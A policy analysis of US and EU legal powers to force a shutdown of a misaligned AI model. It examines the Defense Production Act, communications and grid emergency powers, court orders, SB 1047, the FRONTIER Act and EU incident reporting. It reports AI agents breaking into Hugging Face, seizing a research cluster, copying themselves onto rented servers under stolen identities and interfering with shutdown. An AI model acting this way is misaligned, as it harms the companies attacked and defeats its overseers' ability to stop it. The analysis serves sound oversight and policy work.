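The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) is a more likely basis for an order to an American developer, because it does not require a foreign interest or, at present, a declared emergency. The president only has to consider the order "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". The Act's definition of national defence, quoted in National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing Should Prompt Congressional Reevaluation*, covers homeland security, the protection of critical infrastructure, and emergency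 preparedness under part of the Stafford Act. That part applies to hazards resulting from "an accidental or man-caused event" (OpenJurist, *42 USC 5195a*). Stopping a misaligned model could therefore count as national defence even without an enemy.

Administrations interpret the term broadly. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes $42 million for a gas pipeline to New York and up to $425 million for upgrading 13 coal-fired power plants. But these are payments under Title III of the Act, which recipients have no reason to challenge in court, while a developer would have strong reason to challenge an order under Title I.

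Title I contains the DPA's power to compel, which *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) divides into two parts. The government can require a company to fill defence orders before any others, and routinely does. It can also make a company accept a contract, or "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions the president thinks appropriate. Rozenshtein, a law professor, cites research by the former military appeals judge James Baker showing that the government has barely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

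Allocation comes closest to a power to stop a company's activity. Commerce Department regulations allow directives that order a company to stop making an item or prohibit the use of selected facilities. Read alone, that wording would cover a model and the data centre it runs in. But the regulations reserve allocation for cases where supply is too short to meet defence needs, or where giving defence orders priority would badly disrupt supply. The Act also requires the president to find that a material is scarce before controlling its general distribution in the marketplace. Shutting down a model because it is dangerous would neither relieve a shortage nor help supply the armed forces.

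The government might get around this by using the ordinary priority power. Because computing capacity is scarce, the Pentagon could displace the model by placing a priority order for all the machines running it. The government would have to know which machines those were and have real defence work to run on them. A judge who noticed that the work had been invented to displace the model would probably disapprove.

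A court would likely uphold a priority order for computing time. It would likely reject an open-ended order to stop a model, though the government could make a respectable argument that the wording of the allocation power permits one. The penalty for wilfully disobeying Title I is at most a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. A frontier developer could easily pay the fine, but the prison term may give its executives more reason to comply.

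### Getting information out of a developer

The DPA is much more useful for finding out what happened. Section 705, in Title VII, lets the president demand reports and records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony when necessary to administer or enforce the Act. The president must first define the purpose of the inquiry and check that no agency already has adequate data.

President Biden used Section 705 in Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. The order required companies developing very large models to tell the government about their training, cybersecurity and safety-test results (Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023)). They also had to report who held the model weights. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That did not change Section 705, so a president could still issue a similar demand.

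After the Hugging Face break-in, such a demand could have covered the logs that Representative Casar asked for and did not get. Section 705 might also support a weaker version of Wasil and colleagues' proposal to place auditors inside AI companies, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. A court would probably accept a demand about a specific incident that threatened infrastructure, but a permanent inspection programme would be harder to defend because it would be less closely related to administering a defence production law. Rozenshtein recalls that Republicans called even Biden's reporting rules "overreach".

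### The DPA's expiry date

Most of the DPA may soon lapse. In December 2025 Congress moved its expiry date from January 30 to September 30, 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). The August draft of a stopgap funding law would have moved the date to December 11, 2026 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). The final version became law in early September and funds the government until the same day (GovConWire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*). The DPA last lapsed in October and November 2025. During a lapse, a developer could ignore a new Title I order. Section 705 by its own terms lasts two years beyond the Act, but the expiry clause also covers that section, so a developer would dispute whether it was still in force.

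A bill to extend the DPA to 2031 would also narrow it. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that the president could use Title I only for a declared national emergency, a natural disaster under the Stafford Act or a public health emergency. To use it for an AI incident, the president would first have to declare a national emergency, which can be done within hours. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but as of August the Senate had no companion bill.

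### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) against the frontier developer Anthropic, whose contract prohibited the use of its Claude models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon had accepted those terms, but in January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum requiring AI contracts to allow "any lawful use". On February 24 he told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to agree to this by that Friday or face an order under the DPA.

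Rozenshtein thinks the answer depends on what the government was demanding. If it wanted the same model without the contractual limits, it could argue that only the terms of sale had changed. Anthropic could reply that Claude without limits was a product it did not sell to anyone. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who has studied how the DPA applies to AI, thinks neither argument is "a slam dunk". If the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to retrain the model, its case would be weaker, because a retrained model looks like a new product, and Commerce regulations by default let a company reject an order for something it does not supply. Retraining would also raise the unsettled question of whether the First Amendment protects a developer's choices about what its model will say.

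Anthropic refused. Business Today's *Trump vs Anthropic* (2026) reported that Trump directed all federal agencies that Friday to stop using Anthropic's tools. The government does not appear to have issued a Defense Production Act order, so no court ruled on the question.

The Pentagon wanted a model that would do more, but after a loss of control the government would want a model to stop. Rozenshtein's distinction between existing and new products still helps. An order to supply the government with an older, safer version would concern an existing product, and an order to repair a misaligned model would concern a new one. An order to stop a model fits a procurement statute least well of the three, because it does not ask for any product.

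The dispute also showed how the government can get results by threatening to use a power, without winning in court. Because disobedience is a crime, a company that received an order would probably comply under protest and ask for a restraining order within days. Rozenshtein quotes Baker's remark that having a power available can be "sufficient leverage" to get a result through consultation. The administration may have used similar leverage when it got Anthropic to suspend access to one of its models.

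### Closing networks

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 treats radio and wire differently, so the president's powers under it are narrower than JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) suggests. That article calls the powers sweeping and summarises them as available in "wartime" or a "national emergency". Some commentators think the section gives the president an internet "kill switch". Gigafact's *Does president have broad powers over communications networks during wars and emergencies* describes this interpretation and a bipartisan bill to amend the statute.

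The president can close radio stations or have the government take control of them after proclaiming a "state of public peril or disaster or other national emergency". This power has no fixed time limit. To do the same with wire communications, the president must proclaim a war or a threat of war involving the United States, and the power ends no later than six months after the war or threat does. Congress added the wire power in January 1942, weeks after Pearl Harbor, and the committee report in the Congressional Serial Set also describes it as a power for "time of war or threat of war".

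The distinction is awkward for an AI incident because data centres mostly use fibre-optic cables, which fall under the wire power. In a peacetime emergency, the president might be able to close mobile phone masts, but this would cut off the public and responders while leaving the servers connected. If there was a threat of war, the government could argue that a data centre is a "facility or station for wire communication", because the Act's definition of wire communication includes equipment and services incidental to transmission. That would probably cover the centre's network links, but it is less certain to cover the processors running the model.

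The government could sometimes restrict part of a network instead of closing all of it. An early Justice Department opinion concluded that the president could control a radio station to block particular messages harmful to national security. By analogy, the president might be able to order a network company to block traffic from certain addresses during a threat of war. A modern court would probably doubt that an AI accident amounted to a threat of war unless another country was involved. A person who defied the order would face a fine of up to $1,000 and a year in prison, and a company would face a fine of up to $5,000.

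The president has delegated these powers to the Director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, who can use them only after the president makes the required proclamation. The office mostly gives policy advice and has no network engineers on call, so the director would depend heavily on other agencies.

### Cutting the power

The emergency powers over electricity, which models need to run, are mainly for maintaining supply. Under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the Energy Department can order companies, without a hearing, to generate, deliver or transmit power during a war or an electricity emergency. In 2025 it used this section to keep ageing coal plants running. Orders that conflict with environmental law last up to 90 days, and the department can renew them. An order to cut off a data centre would make sense under this section if the grid was short of power. If the only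 problem was the model running there, a court would probably find that there was no electricity emergency.

Section 215A, which Congress added in 2015, is closer. Once the president declares a "grid security emergency", the Secretary of Energy can order whatever measures are necessary to protect or restore the reliability of critical parts of the grid. Orders last 15 days at a time. They bind the owners, operators and users of critical electric infrastructure, and a large data centre might count as a user. If a model were attacking the grid from that data centre, disconnecting it would protect the grid.

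However, except for physical attacks and natural events such as solar storms, the definition requires a "malicious act using electronic communication" or an electromagnetic pulse. A misaligned model may act without a malicious person directing it. The government could argue that an act is malicious if it is meant to cause damage, whoever or whatever performs it. The data centre's owner could reply that malice is a human state of mind. During a blackout, a judge would probably side with the government, since Congress wanted the grid protected and the attack would look like any other.

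Data centres have backup generators, which would keep the model running for hours or days after a power cut. Engineers at the site can stop the model much faster and without cutting off every other customer in the building.

### Asking a judge instead

A court order avoids some of these problems because a judge can tailor it to particular machines. FBI warrants require evidence of a crime, but the government can also bring a civil case and ask for a temporary restraining order. A judge can grant one within hours without hearing the other side, and it normally lasts up to 14 days. Anyone who disobeys is in contempt of court, and the judge can impose daily fines that increase until they become a serious financial burden.

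In April 2011 the Justice Department used such an order against Coreflood, a botnet that stole banking details. The order allowed the department to run substitute control servers, which sent a stop command to the program on infected computers in the United States. The department based its case on statutes against fraud and illegal interception, which might not cover a misaligned model's actions. In 1895 the Supreme Court upheld an injunction against leaders of a railway strike that was obstructing the mail and interstate commerce, without requiring a specific statute as the basis for the injunction. The department could try the same argument if an AI system was disrupting hospitals or banks, but modern judges would be cautious about relying on such an old and broad precedent.

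A judge can also order a company to help carry out a warrant under the All Writs Act, a 1789 statute. In 1977 the Supreme Court used it to make a telephone company help the FBI record which numbers a suspect dialled. In 2016 a magistrate judge in New York refused to make Apple unlock an iPhone, finding that Congress had chosen not to give the government that power. Ordering a cloud company to suspend an account is closer to the telephone case, since the company does this every day, while ordering a developer to build a tool that finds copies of its model is closer to the Apple case.

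### The powers compared

The last column gives the likely result if the government ordered an unwilling American company to stop a model.

| | Trigger | Power | Who must obey | Duration | Likely view of a court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stafford Act** | President finds that states need federal help | Money, supplies, direction of federal agencies | Federal agencies | No fixed end | No power to stop a model |
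| **National Emergencies Act** | President declares an emergency | Makes other statutes available | Nobody directly | One year, renewable | No power by itself |
| **IEEPA** | Declared emergency over a largely foreign threat | Block or prohibit transactions and use of property | Anyone under US jurisdiction | As long as the emergency | Valid with a real foreign interest, otherwise probably invalid |
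| **DPA, Title I** | President finds it necessary for national defence | Priority orders, forced contracts, allocation | US companies | Until the Act expires, now December 11, 2026 | Priority orders valid, a plain stop order probably invalid |
| **DPA, section 705** | Information needed to administer the Act | Records, inspections, testimony | Any person in the US | Same, with a disputed two-year extension | Probably valid for information, but cannot stop a model |
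| **Section 706, radio** | Proclaimed national emergency | Close or control radio stations | Station owners | No fixed end | Valid for radio, of little use against a data centre |
| **Section 706, wire** | Proclaimed war or threat of war | Close or control wire facilities | Network owners, perhaps data centres | Up to six months after the threat ends | Probably invalid without a foreign adversary |
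| **Federal Power Act, 202(c)** | War or electricity emergency | Order generation and delivery | Power companies | Temporary, often 90 days, renewable | Probably invalid unless power is short |
| **Federal Power Act, 215A** | President declares a grid security emergency | Measures to protect the grid | Owners, operators and users of critical grid equipment | 15 days, renewable | Probably valid if the model is attacking the grid |
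| **Restraining order** | A legal claim and urgent harm | Whatever the judge orders | The parties and those helping them | 14 days, then a hearing | Depends on finding a law the model or its developer has broken |

### Case D: copies in three places

Suppose copies of an American developer's model are running on an American cloud company's servers in Virginia and Ireland, and on a local provider's servers in a third country. The copies opened their cloud accounts with stolen identities and are paying their bills. The developer has stopped the model on its own machines and wants the other copies stopped too.

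In Virginia, the quickest method is to telephone the cloud company. Cloud companies' terms of service normally let them suspend accounts opened with false identities, so a willing company could act within an hour or two of finding the right machines. It may hesitate if it is unsure which accounts are involved, because cutting off a hospital by mistake could lead to a lawsuit. Section 707 of the DPA (50 U.S.C. 4557) protects anyone who complies with an order under the Act from liability for damages, even if a court later finds the order invalid. A cloud company might therefore welcome an order that a developer would fight. The Congressional Research Service lists Section 707 among the few sections of the Act that never expire, but the power to issue new orders does expire.

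If the company refused, the government could probably get a restraining order within a day. A DPA order might take about as long to draft and sign, and Commerce regulations can give a company as little as six hours to accept or reject a priority order in an emergency. IEEPA would work well if the stolen identities belonged to foreigners or the accounts were in a foreign company's name, since the president could prohibit the cloud company from serving them. But the cloud company may not know whether a customer is foreign. An executive order of January 2021 used IEEPA to require American cloud providers to verify foreign customers, and the Commerce Department proposed a rule in January 2024 but does not appear to have finalized it.

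American orders also have some force in Ireland, because the cloud company is American and can probably close the account from its headquarters. If a separate Irish subsidiary runs the servers, its lawyers will want to check Irish and European law first, which could take a day or more. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a warrant can obtain data that the company stores abroad. This would help investigators see what the copies had done, but the Act does not authorize them to shut anything down.

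The United States cannot use any emergency statute to command the local provider in the third country. It could use IEEPA to freeze the provider's American assets and forbid American companies to supply it with chips or software, and the copies abroad would help to show the foreign threat that IEEPA requires. The Treasury can impose sanctions within days, but they work by harming a company financially until it changes its behaviour, so they are poorly suited to a provider that may not know it is hosting the copies. Such a provider would need a warning, evidence and probably an order from its own government. It might act on the same day if that government cooperated, but the copies could otherwise run for months.

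The copies can also move to new servers. If they can rent these in minutes, an order that lists specific accounts will be out of date before the judge signs it. The government would need one order covering any account that matched a technical description, and the developer would have to supply that description.

### Whether the existing powers are enough

*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) lists the DPA and IEEPA among the most promising existing laws for overseeing frontier AI. The Center for American Progress similarly wrote that the White House could use both to address the challenges of AI. Neither source focuses on an emergency shutdown, but an emergency would in some ways strengthen their argument, because judges are reluctant to overrule a president while damage is spreading and most companies obey an order before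 challenging it in court. The tariffs that the Supreme Court struck down in February 2026 had been in force for most of the previous year. In Case D, even a legally doubtful order might last long enough to get the copies off American servers.

Bullock and colleagues also think a robust system for tracking and licensing frontier models would almost certainly require new legislation. Courts have become less willing to accept stretched readings of statutes. The Supreme Court rejected the use of emergency powers to forgive student loans and to impose a vaccine-or-test rule on large employers, as a group that campaigns against such powers correctly notes in an opinion article in The Hill. If the government's power is uncertain, a developer's lawyers also have a reason to advise waiting, and in a fast incident a day's delay could be as bad as a refusal. And if presidents may stretch these statutes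 to stop a dangerous model, they may also stretch them to punish a company over a contract dispute, which has been a practical concern since February.

The existing powers are probably adequate for demanding records, protecting a cooperating cloud company from lawsuits and acting against foreign-held accounts. They would be unreliable for keeping a model switched off for months over its developer's objections. Case C, in which a model sabotages research inside an American company, would be especially difficult because it might involve no foreign interest, no threat to the grid and no stolen account. The president could use section 705 to find out what the model was doing, but would have no clear power to make the company stop it.

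## Laws that would require a full shutdown capability

Congress wrote the existing emergency statutes for other purposes, so they are poorly suited to stopping a model. The best-known early proposal for an AI-specific rule, California's SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. No American law in force appears to require a frontier developer to have that ability, and none expressly lets an official order a frontier model shut down.

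People often use the term AI "kill switch" for three different things: the technical ability to stop a model, a legal duty to stop it in certain circumstances, and an official's power to order it stopped. OpenAI shut down its models in July 2026 although no official is known to have ordered it to. In another incident, a company might be able to stop its model but refuse, or an official might order a shutdown that the company could not carry out.

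### What SB 1047 required

The text of the bill is in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), part of a database of AI laws. It defines a "full shutdown" as stopping all of the following:

- the training of a covered model
- any covered model that the developer controls
- all derivatives of a covered model that the developer controls

A covered model was one that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train, or an expensive fine-tuned version of such a model. Derivatives included plain copies, modified copies and copies combined with other software. Before starting training, the developer would have needed the ability to shut everything down "promptly", so the bill would have covered a large research model that nobody planned to release.

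SB 1047 would also have created a limited duty to use the shutdown capability. The bill required each developer to write a safety protocol that described in detail when it would carry out a full shutdown, and then to follow the protocol as written. The developer would have chosen the conditions itself and could have made them very narrow, although the protocol as a whole had to meet a general standard of reasonable care.

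No official could have ordered a shutdown under the bill. The state Attorney General could have sued over a violation and asked a judge for an injunction. If the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30 percent for a later violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum penalty would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

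The bill also required a developer carrying out a shutdown to consider, "as appropriate", whether the shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. This was sensible, because a hospital or a power company might depend on the model. But the bill didn't explain how to weigh that disruption against the danger of leaving the model running, and developers may not know which of their customers run critical systems. A developer reluctant to shut down its model could therefore have used this requirement to justify a delay.

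Under the bill, cloud companies had a similar duty, which an analysis for the California State Assembly listed among the "know your customer" rules. Operators of large computing clusters had to be able to shut down the machines a customer was using to train or run models. This applied only if the customer was renting enough computing power to train a covered model, which is far more than running a copy requires.

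### The objections and the veto

Developers of open-weight models complained that they could not switch off copies on other people's computers. Legislators responded by limiting the shutdown requirement to models that the developer controls. This made compliance possible but excluded the copies that would be hardest to stop. A company that had published its weights could have complied by turning off its own servers while thousands of other copies kept running.

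Developers also objected to being liable for what other people did with their models. A copy that someone else had cheaply fine-tuned still counted as a derivative, and the original developer had to take reasonable care that it did not pose an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The bill excluded harm that the developer's own work had not caused or materially enabled, but lawyers would have struggled to predict how a court would apply that exclusion to a model modified by strangers. The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2024), thought the bill would have "stifled AI innovation".

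Newsom also vetoed the bill because he feared it could create a "false sense of security" by targeting only large and expensive models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). He also complained that it ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions, as the Washington Examiner's *Newsom vetos ‘well-intentioned’ AI safety bill* (2024) reported.

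Neither of Newsom's reasons is specifically about the shutdown requirement. He was right that small models can do harm, but this is a better argument for covering more models than for covering none. The July 2026 incident also weakens his point about high-risk settings, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in a test environment, and a law based on how customers use a model would probably not have covered them.

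### What remained in state law

SB 53, which California passed a year later, dropped SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut down their models. An amended version of the bill would have required developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model in a critical incident. A 2025 committee analysis for the California State Assembly stressed that this was "a disclosure requirement only" and that, unlike SB 1047, the bill did not require the shutdown capability itself. The disclosure requirement does not appear to be in the final law either.

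SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a company promises in its framework to shut down a model under certain conditions, breaking that promise could lead to a fine. New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law work the same way. None of the three laws requires a company to make such a promise.

### The federal bills

U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. The bill would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department and require developers to take part and hand over code, training data or model weights on request. A developer that refused could not deploy its model and would be fined at least $1 million a day.

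The bill defines loss of control broadly enough to cover any AI system that "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators". But a loss of control would not trigger a shutdown. The department would recommend containment measures and suggest options to Congress, including nationalisation. A developer that cooperated with the tests could keep running its model even if the results were alarming. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes that the bill gives the department no regulatory oversight of developers, but predicts that the reporting duty and penalties will grow into regulation anyway. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*.

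The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give the Secretary of Commerce a much stronger power. The Secretary could suspend or restrict a developer's work on a frontier model, including training and internal use, if that work presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines catastrophic risk much as the state laws do, but the Secretary could act before the harm occurred. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in.

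An order would go through these stages:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too close.
2. The provisional order lasts up to 45 days. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide.
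3. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it, but only after making a new finding.
4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. The order stays in force unless the court suspends it.

Courts could review a provisional order before the final order only on constitutional grounds, so a developer might have to keep a model off for weeks before it could contest the facts in court. This is a considerable power, but it would avoid much of the delay that makes ordinary litigation unsuitable for an emergency. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day for each violation. A wilful violation could also bring up to 10 years in prison, according to PolicyRisk.

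The FRONTIER Act would also be the only means for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a developer's use of a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A president could no longer use the Defense Production Act for that purpose unless Congress amended it to refer to the new power. This would protect companies from improvised orders like those discussed in the previous section, but it would leave the government with no obvious alternative if the Commerce Secretary hesitated.

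A new Under Secretary for AI Security would advise the Secretary, collect incident reports and license outside evaluators. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists these and many other jobs, and criticises the bill for doing so little to set up the office that would do them. The office would need engineers on call as well as people to write rules. BillTrack50 showed the bill as referred to committee in August.

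Other bills would give the job to different departments. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would pause advanced AI development, outlaw superintelligent systems and some of their precursors, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) argues that the ban would reach existing systems. Officials would still need a way to enforce the ban quickly once a prohibited system was running. Bills before Congress would therefore put Commerce, Homeland Security, Energy or a new department at the centre of AI oversight.

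The administration has so far relied on voluntary promises. In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of major AI companies signed an accord on internal monitoring, outside reviews and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms for the companies as "police yourselves". Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that the accord is not legally binding.

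### Amodei's outline and the reply from David Sacks

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has asked for a power that would apply earlier, before a model is dangerous enough to cause an emergency. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation based on five principles:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- outside evaluators working inside the companies
- a speed limit on AI that improves AI
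- pacing the frontier as a whole

He rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

Under this outline, the government could block a training run as well as a release. In *AI*, a newsletter post on who will write the rules, Parekh (2026) calls the combination "something close to a license to train", because an agency could act even without an imminent risk. Amodei wants a defined administrative process so that such decisions are not arbitrary or secret. Anthropic has a particular interest in this after its dispute with the Pentagon in February. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders published an essay that also called for limits on AI capabilities, but Parekh points out that it gave government no role in enforcing them.

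Blocking a training run would not stop a finished model that had already escaped. But an agency with the power to block runs would have to know what each company was training and where, which would be very useful during an incident. Evaluators inside the companies might also notice sabotage that outsiders could not see.

| | Must the developer be able to stop the model? | Must it stop in set circumstances? | Can an official order it to stop? |
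|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yes, if it controls the model | Yes, under conditions it writes itself | No, but the Attorney General could ask a judge |
| SB 53, RAISE Act and Illinois law | No | Only if its own published framework promises this | No |
| Hawley and Blumenthal bill | No | It may not deploy a model if it refuses to take part in testing | No |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Not expressly | Only after an order | Yes, the Commerce Secretary |
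| Amodei's outline | Not one of the five principles | It must wait before a much stronger model helps build the next | Yes, for training and release |

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has criticised Amodei's ideas since the first essay in September. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that he replied then that AI companies don't need the government's permission to slow down. Anthropic has since slowed down without it, delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks and adopting a 14-day wait before new models work on their successors. Parekh notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. But voluntary restraint depends on the company accepting that there is a danger, and emergency powers are mainly for cases where it doesn't.

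In October, Sacks objected to a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would set the threshold for a frontier model at 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his fear that this would eventually cover much smaller start-ups. That is a reasonable objection to the number, which Congress could raise. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that after the November essay, Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from competition. Large companies can afford more lawyers than start-ups can, but a power to block the most capable models would restrict Anthropic and its closest rivals first. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described the reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

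### How a developer shuts down a hosted model

None of these texts explains how to shut down a model. If the model runs on servers that the developer controls, the work would probably involve five jobs:

1. The developer stops answering customers' requests and removes the model from the machines that serve them. It has to do this in every data centre, including those of cloud companies that resell access.
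2. Engineers stop any training run that is changing the model or using its output to train another one. They also lock the saved checkpoints, because each is a usable copy.
3. Security staff end the sessions of agents working inside the company and revoke their passwords and keys. An agent may have started ordinary programs that will keep running without the model, so staff have to find those as well.
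4. The developer contacts customers with their own fine-tuned versions or dedicated servers. It can stop the copies it hosts, but a customer has to stop any copy on its own machines.
5. Someone deals with the services that depend on the model. The developer might switch them to an older version that it considers safe, or warn hospitals and utilities before cutting them off.

If agents were attacking someone, staff would first revoke the agents' access and deal with the checkpoints later. They would also need to save the logs for investigators.

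The developer then has to check that everything has stopped, since it may miss a version, as OpenAI did in July. A legal requirement could help by making companies keep an inventory and practise using it. SB 1047 would have required a yearly outside audit, which might have exposed a bad inventory before an emergency.

The shutdown method also has to work when the model interferes with it. OpenAI's agents gained full control of a research cluster in July, so a stop command sent through that cluster might have failed. Staff would need another way to cut off the machines, such as disconnecting them by hand.

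### Released and stolen weights

A shutdown, like a recall, fails for released or stolen weights because the developer cannot reach copies on other people's machines. A developer could supply software that requires permission each time the model starts, but anyone with the weights could run them using different software, as thieves certainly would.

The FRONTIER Act deals with modified copies in more detail than SB 1047 did. An order would normally cover versions that someone had fine-tuned, compressed or merged with another model. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. It would probably not bind someone with no ties to the developer who had already downloaded the weights, even if it covered their version.

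### Shutdown laws in the four cases

In Case A, where agents break into another company, a shutdown requirement would help once the developer knew its own model was responsible. If SB 1047 had been law and had covered the models involved in July, OpenAI would already have needed a way to stop them promptly, and might have found the last version sooner. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could have ordered OpenAI to stop using related models internally, but would have had to connect a break-in that injured nobody to a risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage.

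A full shutdown would usually be excessive in Case B, where an agent misuses access that its operator gave it. Turning off a popular model because it sometimes deletes databases would disrupt many customers using it safely. The FRONTIER Act allows narrower orders, such as a ban on one use of a model, which would suit this case much better. But lost files would rarely amount to a catastrophic risk, so the Secretary would probably lack the power to issue such an order.

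The FRONTIER Act would add the most in Case C, sabotage inside the developer's own network, because it expressly covers internal use. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the largest developers would have to hire licensed evaluators, who would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary. An order would also normally cover later models trained largely on the suspect model's output. If the developer had already finished training the successor, the Secretary might have to name it separately.

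The developer cannot shut down the copies in Case D because they run on servers that other companies rent out. SB 1047's rule for cloud companies would have helped only if the copies were renting enough computing power to train a covered model. A FRONTIER Act order would probably not bind a cloud company with no connection to the developer. The Act's ban on using other federal powers applies only to a developer's own work with a model, so the government could probably still use its existing emergency powers against the escaped copies.

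## The European Union: the AI Office and the crisis mechanisms

The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model. The FRONTIER Act would create a similar power in the United States. But the AI Office is a regulator and has no emergency responders. The EU handles crises through separate cyber, political and civil protection bodies, and no published text appears to explain how a report to the AI Office would reach any of them.

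### The two reporting tracks

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, treats models and systems separately. A model is the trained network, such as GPT-5.6 Sol. A system is a product built around a model, such as a program that ranks job applicants.

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The developer must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities "as appropriate". The Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

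Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, mostly those used in sensitive areas such as hiring, policing and critical infrastructure. Their providers report serious incidents to national market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale (Latham & Watkins, *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, 2025). Providers normally have 15 days to report, but 10 after a death and two after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The authority must then take appropriate measures within seven days and notify the Commission.

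The second track is probably of little use yet. The European Commission had expected it to start in August 2026, but the digital omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, in many cases to December 2, 2027. Most of the agents in the known incidents would not count as high-risk anyway, because writing code is not one of the listed uses.

Both tracks rely on the same definition, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes from Article 3(49). A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of these results:

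- death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This definition is wider than the American state definition because it has no billion-dollar threshold. An agent that wiped a company's database might qualify, if a regulator accepted that data is property. DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. The definition still requires harm, so a model that escapes its developer's control without damaging anything has not caused a serious incident.

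### Deadlines in the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice for general-purpose models turns "without undue delay" into a number of days. Signing it is voluntary, and a developer that does not sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI has signed the whole Code. The safety and security chapter sets these deadlines for the first report:

| What the model's involvement led to | Days to report |
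|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack, the theft of model weights or a model copying itself out | 5 |
| A person's death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 |

The period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved or reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, the developer must then send updates every four weeks until the incident is resolved and a final report within 60 days after that. It must describe the chain of events, the people affected and the root cause, which is far more detail than California's "short and plain statement".

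The Code treats loss of control as one of four risks that every signatory must assess and reduce, but it sets no deadline for reporting loss of control itself. There is a deadline for reporting that a model has copied its own weights out of the company, because the five-day category covers "(self-)exfiltration". The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says there is "no obvious reporting clock" if a model misbehaves without concrete harm. A developer reporting a serious incident should mention related near misses, but does not have to report a near miss that occurs alone.

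### What OpenAI reported

OpenAI notified the AI Office of the July break-in, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on September 18. The public accounts don't say when. OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face on July 20, so the five-day deadline would have fallen on July 25, ten days before California's.

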